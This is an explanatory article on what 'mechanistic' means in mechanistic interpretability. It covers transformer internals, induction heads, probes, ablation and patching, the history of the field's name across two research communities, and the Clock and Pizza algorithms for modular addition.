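# What "mechanistic" means in mechanistic interpretability

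## What do interpretability researchers look at inside a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, translation systems and image classifiers, by studying their internal workings. Benchmarks and safety tests, by contrast, record only a network's outputs. Researchers in the field largely agree on which parts of a network can be studied, but disagree about what makes such a study "mechanistic".

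### The parts of a network

A neural network takes in numbers that represent an input, such as a sentence, applies a series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and produces numbers that represent an output. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error; afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. The activations are the intermediate results of a single run, and they vary with the input.

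A neuron is a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function (a common one turns every negative number into zero) and passes on a single number. Neurons that work at the same stage form a layer.

Most current research in the field concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds its own results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of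 the field, write one layer like this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that layer $\ell$ receives. $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ (for "multi-layer perceptron") is a block of neurons that processes each token separately.

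Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For every token, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and writes a blend of their values, using those weights, into the current token's stream. When most of the weight falls on one earlier token, researchers say the head "attends to" that token. Elhage and colleagues show that one can analyse where a head gets information from, which depends on the queries and keys, separately from what information it moves, which depends on the values.

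### Why a readable network is still opaque

Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can read every weight, and every activation on any input, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. Researchers can explain little from these numbers alone, though, because nobody chose them with a purpose in mind. Engineers design only the rules of training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the basis of the behaviour that emerges as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher."

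The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out an entire language model as one giant composite function. This description would be complete, but on its own it would be useless for explaining why the model does what it does in a specific context.

Elhage and colleagues took a transformer with a single layer of attention heads and no MLP block, and converted its weights into tables that show how one earlier token and the current token together change the probability of the next. They thought nothing about the model's algorithm remained mysterious, but the tables held far too much for a person to keep in mind. They compared their understanding to that of someone who looks at a large database and knows what it means to query it.

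Single neurons are also hard to interpret. Many respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, a property called polysemanticity, so a neuron often has no single meaning. One popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

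### A small example: continuing "ABABA"

A language model tends to continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". The letters can stand for any tokens, so a stored table of common word pairs cannot explain the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and traced the behaviour to pairs of heads. Each pair consists of a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

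The previous-token head attends from each position to the token before it and copies information about that token into the current position. The stream at each "B" then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

The induction head acts at the final "A", where its query encodes A. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head has written, so the key at each position encodes the token one place earlier. The query therefore matches best at the positions that follow an A, which are the positions of the Bs. The induction head attends to those positions and copies B into the stream at the final position, which raises the score of B as the next token. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes an example in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where head 11 in layer 4 serves as the previous-token head for head 5 in layer 5.

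One layer of ordinary attention cannot do this. At the outset, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the B and the later A share no information, so an earlier layer has to mark the B with its predecessor before a later layer can find it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, put that reasoning to the test by altering the architecture. They let every head blend the key at each position $j$ with the key one place before it,

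$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This hands the model the shifted key for free. One-layer transformers with the change became markedly better at predicting tokens late in a text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer transformers hardly showed.

Researchers sometimes use "induction head" for the second head and sometimes for the pair. Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. The definition does not mention a previous-token head, so a head can meet it regardless of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025)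 measures the attention half of the definition as the average attention weight that a head places on the correct earlier token in such a sequence.

The rule "whatever followed A before will follow A again" can give wrong predictions on real text. Olsson and colleagues tested a model on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, before and after the brief stretch of training in which induction heads form. Afterwards the model was much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

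Suppose a researcher removes one of the two heads. Without the previous-token head, the keys at the Bs no longer encode the A that came before, so the induction head has nothing to match. Without the induction head, that information is still in the residual stream, but nothing uses it to copy B to the end. In either case, the model's preference for B should fall. A fall would show that the prediction depended on the missing head, at least on this input and with the rest of the network unchanged. If the preference did not fall, the researcher could not conclude that the head had played no part, since another head may do the same job.

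In a 2022 study of 34 transformers, Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 removals of this kind. They measured the effect on in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of that improvement appeared to come from induction heads. They called the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP blocks, and they had no removals for their full-scale models, where the case rested mainly on correlation. In 2025, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a different class that other researchers had proposed as an explanation of in-context learning.

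### The working vocabulary

The word *feature* has two uses. It can mean a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "the token before this one was A", or the internal direction or unit that encodes the property, here the pattern of numbers that the previous-token head writes into the stream at each B. Barez and colleagues define features in the second way and require that the pattern both predict the concept and have a causal effect on behaviour associated with it.

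A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network, made up of components and the connections between them, that researchers think performs a particular task. For example, the previous-token head, the induction head and the connection from the first to the second form a small circuit for continuing repeated sequences.

A *probe* is a separate, usually very simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, one could train a probe on the activations entering the second layer to predict the preceding token at every position.

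*Saliency methods* score each part of an input by its influence on the output, often by computing how much a tiny change to that part would change the output. For the input "ABABA", such a method might highlight the earlier A and B, but it would not reveal that one head had marked the B with information that another head used to locate it.

Probes and saliency methods leave the network's internal computation as it is. Ablation and activation patching interfere with it.

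*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component to see how the output changes. The simplest way is to multiply the component's activations by zero. OpenAI's researchers used ablation on a small model that they had trained with nearly all its weights at zero, hoping to make it easier to understand. One of its tasks was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers isolated a circuit for this task that used two neurons and one attention head. The circuit still did the task after they deleted the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task once they deleted the circuit's few connections.

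*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In the running example, a researcher would run the model on "ACACA", save the induction head's output at the last position, and insert it at the same point during a run on "ABABA". If the prediction moved from B towards C, the inserted activation would have carried the answer. Patching can therefore test what a component contributes, whereas ablation tests whether the output depends on the component.

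### Three readings of "mechanistic"

On the philosophical reading, from the philosophy of science, an explanation is mechanistic if it shows how organised parts and their activities produce a behaviour. On the algorithmic reading, it is mechanistic if it recovers the procedure the network has learned, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. On the community reading, work is mechanistic if it comes from the group of researchers who built their field under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

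The induction head satisfies all three fairly well, which is partly why it is an appealing example. A probe can satisfy some but not others. Suppose a researcher trains the probe described above, finds that it correctly predicts the preceding token at nearly every position, and publishes the result without intervening on the network.

The probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether any later part of the network uses it, so on the philosophical reading this result is not yet a mechanistic explanation. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond represents the word.

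Under the algorithmic reading, it is less clear whether the probe's finding is mechanistic. The induction procedure needs the identity of the preceding token as an intermediate value, so the probe may have found part of the algorithm. The finding could count even without an intervention, because Elhage and colleagues worked out much of the induction procedure by reading the weights. But the probe does not reveal the rule that leads from this value to the prediction of B.

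*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the name "mechanistic interpretability". One of them, the community reading, describes a paper's authors instead of their methods or aims, so the content of the result hardly matters. Researchers in natural language processing were training probes on language models by 2016, before the name existed. Under the community reading, the same probe could count as mechanistic if it came from one laboratory and as ordinary language-model analysis if it came from another.

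Even a single work can be ambiguous about whether probes are mechanistic. In their survey, Barez and colleagues require mechanistic analysis to make causal claims through interventions, so they hold that a plain probe becomes mechanistic only when someone uses the direction it has found to intervene on the model. Yet they also count probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability.

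In the "ABABA" case, the missing intervention is to overwrite the direction that the probe reads at each B, so that it encodes C instead of A. Suppose the induction head then stopped attending to the Bs and the model's preference for B fell. Under the philosophical reading, this would be the first evidence that the network uses what the probe detects. Under the algorithmic reading, it would add a step to the procedure. Under the community reading, the work's classification would not change.

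## Where did the name "mechanistic interpretability" come from, and whom does it cover?

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published online between March 2020 and April 2021. In the opening article, Olah and his co-authors set out to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights."

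At the time, interpretability research on images mostly meant saliency methods, and researchers increasingly doubted that these gave good explanations. Olah has confirmed more than once that he chose the name to set circuit analysis apart from saliency methods. When a classifier labels a photograph as a car, a saliency method might highlight the pixels around a wheel. A circuit analysis of the same classifier might start with neurons that respond to curves, then follow their weights to later neurons that respond to whole wheels.

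### The first definitions

The name had no explicit definition until 2021. By then several Circuits researchers had moved to the AI company Anthropic, where they began a second series of articles, on transformers. In a talk on the term's history, Wiegreffe (2024) places the switch to transformers in December 2021. In that series, Elhage and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, and compared it to turning a program's binary, the machine instructions a computer runs, back into "human-readable source code." Olah had already drawn parallels between neural networks and computer code in 2015.

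The comparison sets the goal of recovering an algorithm but leaves the method open. It does not mention causes or interventions.

In July 2024 the field held a workshop at a leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers defined the field as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms," and added that researchers often do this by examining weights and activations to identify circuits (ICML, 2024). Here the network has algorithms and the researcher produces mechanisms, whereas philosophers of science look for mechanisms in the system itself. The organisers may not have intended this difference, but their definition is closer to the algorithmic reading than the word "mechanisms" suggests.

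The same site gives some idea of what the organisers thought lay outside the field. They listed representation engineering, which reads and steers a model's overall representations of concepts, among the "non-mechanistic baselines" that mechanistic interpretability should try to beat. They also wanted fair comparisons with linear probes, so in 2024 they treated probes as competing with the field's methods.

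Their call for papers was much broader than their definition. They invited coding tutorials, software, position pieces and anything else that authors could convincingly argue advanced the field. They accepted 93 papers and gave first prize to one on the geometry of concepts in language models, a subject only loosely related to circuits.

### Four senses of the name

Both new and experienced researchers often ask what makes interpretability research "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of the term, two technical and two cultural. Their definitions apply to concrete cases as follows.

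| Sense | What it covers | A case inside it | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal mechanisms leading from input to output through a network's intermediate representations | Studies of induction heads that remove heads and measure the effect | A probe that shows only that some information is present in the activations |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals, including weights and activations | The same probe | A test that looks only at a model's answers to chosen inputs |
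| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | A report from Anthropic's interpretability team, whatever its method | Causal work from 2019 on attention and syntax by language-processing researchers |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | The same 2019 work | A leaderboard that ranks models by score without trying to explain the scores |

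The narrow technical sense takes its idea of a mechanism from causal modelling, where a mechanism is a lawlike function from some variables (the causes) to others (the effects). An example would be an attention head's rule for turning queries and keys into attention weights. The philosophical reading also requires an account of which parts produce the effects and how they are organised, which a function can omit even if it correctly relates causes to effects. Some researchers want a still narrower technical sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output, a standard most of the field's early work would not meet.

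Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow to the broad technical sense may have been inevitable. Reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it, and the usual definitions did not specify which methods were acceptable, so any work that looked inside a network came to count as mechanistic. They observed in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability research rarely referred to causality.

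They apply the narrow cultural sense by classifying each paper according to its lead authors. A paper belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It belongs to the older community if its lead authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language processing.

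Work can therefore be mechanistic in the technical sense but not the cultural one, or the reverse. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues, who came from the older community, published causal evidence about attention and syntax, the kind of evidence the narrow technical sense requires. Saphra and Wiegreffe also acknowledge that some papers from the newer community fall outside the technical definitions.

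### Two communities studying the same models

Olah's contrast with saliency methods made sense in computer vision, which dominated machine learning in 2020. In that year's ICML proceedings, papers that cited the leading vision conference outnumbered those that cited any ACL conference by more than three to one. But saliency had never been the main approach in natural language processing, where researchers mostly studied attention patterns, single neurons and the geometry of representations, or trained probes. They sometimes checked their findings with interventions.

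They also had their own venues. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

These researchers had also learned to be careful with probes, because many early ones appeared to extract more information from random embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) than from trained representations. If a probe does well on random numbers, its accuracy on a real model may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Later studies added baselines and limited how complex a probe could be.

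When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had much the same goals and methods. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour. The induction-head work added an explanation of how pairs of heads interact, and it excited researchers in the older community.

Many of the people who followed them into the subject came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning. Many came because of arguments that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. One common route was MATS, a training programme that has brought newcomers into alignment research since 2021.

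Until mid-2023, the newer community of interpretability researchers shared most of its findings on blogs, on Discord and Slack, at invitation-only workshops, and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some members of the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities, although others wanted more contact with academia. As a result, many language-processing researchers did not know that the new community existed. The newcomers may have taken those researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

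Relations became tense once the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained on social media that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, and others joked that the field kept reinventing probing. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), the newcomers replied that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

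Saphra and Wiegreffe's most striking evidence for the cultural sense is a popular 2022 guide to the field by Neel Nanda, one of its leading researchers. Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture, research taste and standards of evidence rather than giving a strict technical definition. He counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, a 2022 paper that used the technique to help edit a model, but he classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic.

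The credit was also misplaced, because two other groups had applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. In the same period, the new community gave up the contrast that had produced its name by bringing back gradient-based attribution, the technique behind many saliency methods.

Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, distributed millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. This money and enthusiasm then led many in the older community of language-processing researchers to adopt the name, to show that they were taking part in the same conversation. Their use of it produced the broad cultural sense.

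Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in this history and published their account of it at BlackboxNLP itself. They cite social media posts, lists of grants and the example of Nanda's guide, but they do not count how often work got the label because of who wrote it instead of the method it used. Their evidence shows that the cultural usage existed, but not how common it was.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

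Official descriptions of the field have become broader. In the ICML programme for the 2024 event, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Barez, Chan and colleagues) described the field as the study of reverse-engineering trained networks to understand "their learned algorithms and internal structure." The 2025 NeurIPS edition of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was open to any paper that improves researchers' ability to understand networks through their internal states, and its organisers promised an "expansive view" of what that could mean. For the 2026 event, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) describes the field as "the study of how neural networks function."

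The change in wording is weak evidence on its own, since one line in a conference programme is not a carefully considered definition, but the posters at such events support the same conclusion. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop's list (NEMI, 2025) includes a poster on a type of attention head alongside others on the geometry of word embeddings and on detecting when a language model plans ahead. In an online discussion in 2026, someone asked whether people really used the term for linear probes that had nothing to do with mechanisms. Another participant said yes and linked to the posters from that year's ICML workshop. Linear probes, which the 2024 workshop's site presented as a rival method, had thus become a standard example of what the field's name covers.

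Many researchers now use "mech interp" for any attempt to understand, explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internals, so they call the original goal "ambitious mech interp". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases and includes Google DeepMind's programme of that name. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 workshop partly to encourage debate between the two camps.

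Recent surveys have tried to restore a stricter meaning in different ways. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field by its product, an account of a network's inner computations as algorithms that people can understand. They accept methods that only observe a network as well as methods that intervene on it. Barez and colleagues define the field by its method and require interventions. Saphra, who had earlier documented the loose usage, co-wrote that survey, and its definition is close to the narrow technical sense.

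The two definitions conflict over real cases. The tables that Elhage and colleagues derived from a one-layer transformer's weights come close to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's goal, but that analysis involved no intervention, so it would fail Barez and colleagues' test. (One could object that the weights already determine what causes what inside the network, so no intervention is needed.) If a researcher instead removed an attention head, found that the model got worse at a task, and stopped there, the experiment would pass Barez and colleagues' test without recovering an algorithm.

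Simon and colleagues conclude that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They write that many researchers informally assume that activations encode the variables of a computation, layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can at least partly describe. These assumptions are about what networks are like, so a researcher who publishes only probing work could hold all of them.

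### What the community reading can and cannot explain

On the community reading, who wrote a paper predicts whether researchers will call it mechanistic. This explains Nanda's guide better than any technical definition does. If activation patching is mechanistic because it traces causes inside a network, then a paper that relies on it, as ROME does, should usually be mechanistic too. One could defend the guide by arguing that ROME's main contribution was a way to edit models, with patching only a step towards it. But Nanda appealed to culture and taste, so the community reading is the more natural explanation.

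The community reading also helps explain why people disagree about when the field began. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, centres his short history on Olah, whom he describes as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. He warns that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has coloured his view. Barez and colleagues go back much further, counting Geoffrey Hinton's work from 1986 and Jeffrey Elman's from 1991 as part of the field's history, although both came decades before it had a name or a community.

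The label "mechanistic interpretability" used to indicate which community an author came from, but in 2026 a guess based on it would often be wrong. It was a good guide around 2022, when the two groups published in different places and knew little of each other. By late 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe thought the label no longer separated them. Simon and colleagues still describe the field as "deeply associated" with Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism, but add that academic laboratories increasingly pursue it. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* includes a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. Sparse autoencoders became popular through Anthropic's work.

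Under the narrow cultural sense, a paper's label depends on which community its authors belong to, so the label doesn't show whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. If a journal swapped the author lists of two probing papers, one from each community, the papers would swap labels, but the evidence in each would be as strong as before.

Knowing the authors' community can still be a useful hint. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the newer community's studies of attention patterns include causal validation more often than earlier ones did. Its members have also tended to miss older work, including better baselines. A reader might therefore check whether a probing paper from that community compares its probe with one trained on random representations. Omitting this comparison weakens the result, whichever community the paper comes from.

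### Should the label stay loose?

The main argument for a loose label is that it lets more people take part. The NeurIPS workshop in 2025 attracted more than 600 people, and a broad name gives researchers from both traditions a reason to attend. They also give up little by joining. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) describes the event as non-archival, so authors could present unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS or papers already accepted by the main ICML conference.

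A strict definition would also exclude work that the field needs. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), the NeurIPS organisers asked for replications, critiques, datasets and teaching materials, few of which would explain a mechanism. They would accept inconclusive work that documented its weaknesses, but would reject papers that played down or left out important limitations. Reviewers can judge whether a paper's claims are honest in this way without agreeing on what "mechanistic" means.

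Descriptive work also often supplies the targets for causal experiments. If a workshop rejected every probing paper that lacked a causal experiment, it would separate the researchers who find directions in a network's activations from those who test them.

The name's unclear meaning causes problems mostly for readers. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched academic databases for their survey, they missed relevant papers that did not use the name. They also found irrelevant ones, because "mechanistic" is a common word in biology, physics and engineering. An agreed definition would make it easier to tell which unlabelled papers belong to the field, but database searches would still return irrelevant papers and miss the many findings published only on blogs.

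More seriously, readers may think a result shows more than it does. Barez and colleagues point out that papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" support very different conclusions. For example, changing a model's behaviour with an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The label's history makes this confusion more likely. When researchers wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability might one day expose a deceptive model, they usually meant full reverse engineering. A reader today could easily take this to mean a probe for deception, and expect more from the probe than its developers claimed.

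Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a strict definition, which reserves the name "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that concern the network itself, refer to things present in it, trace causes and could turn out to be false. This would clearly separate the field from other interpretability research, but it would also exclude much of the work that the field's own workshops now accept, and nobody has the authority to enforce it.

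The two sides are mostly arguing about different uses of the name. A loose label does little harm when workshops use it to decide who may submit a poster, but much more when readers use it to judge what the poster has shown. Barez and colleagues address the second use without restricting the first. For each method in their survey, they discuss what it assumes about a model's internals, which mechanistic claims it can support and how strong those claims are. Researchers could then present a probing study at a mechanistic interpretability workshop and state in the abstract that the probe found a direction and that nobody has yet intervened on it.

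## What does it mean to reverse-engineer an algorithm from a network?

Under the algorithmic reading, an explanation has to recover the procedure a network has learned. This leaves open what kind of description an algorithm is, and how to tell which algorithm a network follows when several would give the same answers. The usual framework for such questions comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision.

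### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982) argued in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that understanding an information-processing device completely requires describing it in three ways. His example was a supermarket cash register.

At the *computational* level, we describe what the device computes and why. For example, a cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these rules define addition.

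At the *algorithmic* level, one explains how the device does it by specifying a representation for the input and output and a procedure that turns one into the other. Cash registers usually represent prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The choice of representation makes some procedures easy and others hard. For example, multiplying is much harder with Roman numerals than with decimal digits.

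The *implementation* level describes how physical parts carry out the procedure. A child adding two numbers on paper may follow the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in the register.

Marr called the three levels "coupled, but only loosely." Different devices can run the same algorithm, and several algorithms can perform the same computation, so correct answers alone do not show which algorithm a system uses. He urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, especially before knowing what information the system has to represent.

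The algorithmic reading belongs at Marr's middle level, but it also needs a claim about how the network implements the algorithm. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe reverse-engineering as mapping low-level components, such as neurons and circuits, onto the elements of an algorithm that people can understand. Without this mapping, a proposed algorithm would only be a guess that fits the network's outputs.

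A neural network physically runs on a computer chip, but interpretability researchers usually treat its weights and activations as the implementation. A complete explanation is always available at that level, but it is unhelpful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a full trace of a network's calculation on some input amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) says that neural networks don't clearly separate algorithm from implementation, so some explanations of them may involve both.

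### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave one of the most detailed accounts of a learned algorithm. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. The network receives the two numbers and an equals sign, and produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

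The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Memorisation could not explain the network's success on unseen pairs, so it must have learned something more general.

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found treats numbers as angles. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, so that each step is 1/113 of a turn. Then 70 is at 223.0° and 60 is at 191.2°. The angles add up to 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. Dropping a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

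The network does this with several circles at once. On each circle, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is a whole number. Adding 1 to $a$ moves it $k$ steps around the circle, each 1/113 of a full turn. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for frequency 14, the number 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°, after subtracting full turns.

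The embedding, the table that turns each input token into a list of numbers, encodes the cosine and sine of each angle. At frequency 14 these are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60. The attention heads and neurons then combine them according to two standard identities (writing $w$ for $w_k$):

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

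For 70 and 60, the results are about 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle of 17 at frequency 14.

Finally, the output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. If $c = 17$, then $a+b-c = 113$, the angle is exactly 14 turns, and the score is 1. If $c = 18$, the angle falls 44.6° short of 14 turns and the score is 0.71. Because 113 is prime, no other candidate gets a score of 1.

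A single frequency, however, gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. But the cosine for 25 is −0.99 at frequency 35 and −0.42 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies counted equally, the total would be 5 for the answer 17 and about 1.4 for 25. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat differently, but the same principle applies.

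### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the network's embedding. They found only six non-negligible frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. The attention scores and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. Such regularity is unlikely to arise by chance, but many different algorithms might use waves.

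The weights gave more specific support. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores had almost exactly ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activity along these directions closely matched $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, which the procedure requires halfway through the calculation. These functions accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance in each case.

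They also examined the 512 neurons one by one. They could describe 433 of them fairly well with a formula that multiplies sines and cosines of the two inputs at a single frequency. These neurons fell into groups by frequency, and each group affected the scores almost entirely through waves of its own frequency.

The researchers then replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values given by the formulas, and the network's error rose by only 3%, with no loss of accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network considerably worse, but removing everything else from the scores cut the error by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

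The improvements are good evidence that the network gets its correct answers from the algorithm. They also show that the description differs slightly from the network, because the network produces some extra activity that makes its answers a little worse.

Knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues understand what happened during training. They tracked how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how much worse it performed without them. By these measures, the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the network learned the algorithm all at once.

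The least clear step was how the network multiplies numbers that depend on $a$ by numbers that depend on $b$, as the identities require. Attention can multiply because a head's weights and the values it blends both depend on the input, and two of the four heads did compute products of this kind. But each neuron only adds up its inputs and turns negative totals into zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present in the neurons' activity, without fully explaining how the neurons produced them.

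The task was also unusually favourable because the researchers already knew what the network was computing, which Marr wanted people to know before they inferred an algorithm from neurons. The researchers acknowledged that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that their own analysis had taken a lot of manual work.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that learn modular addition do not all use this procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, because it works like adding hours on a clock face, and the new one the Pizza.

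Both algorithms place the numbers on circles. The Clock then adds the two angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The part in the large brackets on the right depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. These lines divide the disc into slices, and the network has to work out which slice the midpoint lies in. The factor in front depends on the difference between the inputs and determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. It reappears in the scores:

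$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both 70 + 60 and 67 + 63 equal 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the Clock gives 17 a score of 1 for both pairs. The Pizza gives it 0.73 for 70 + 60 but only 0.014 for 67 + 63, because 67 and 63 are almost opposite each other on the circle for that frequency, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

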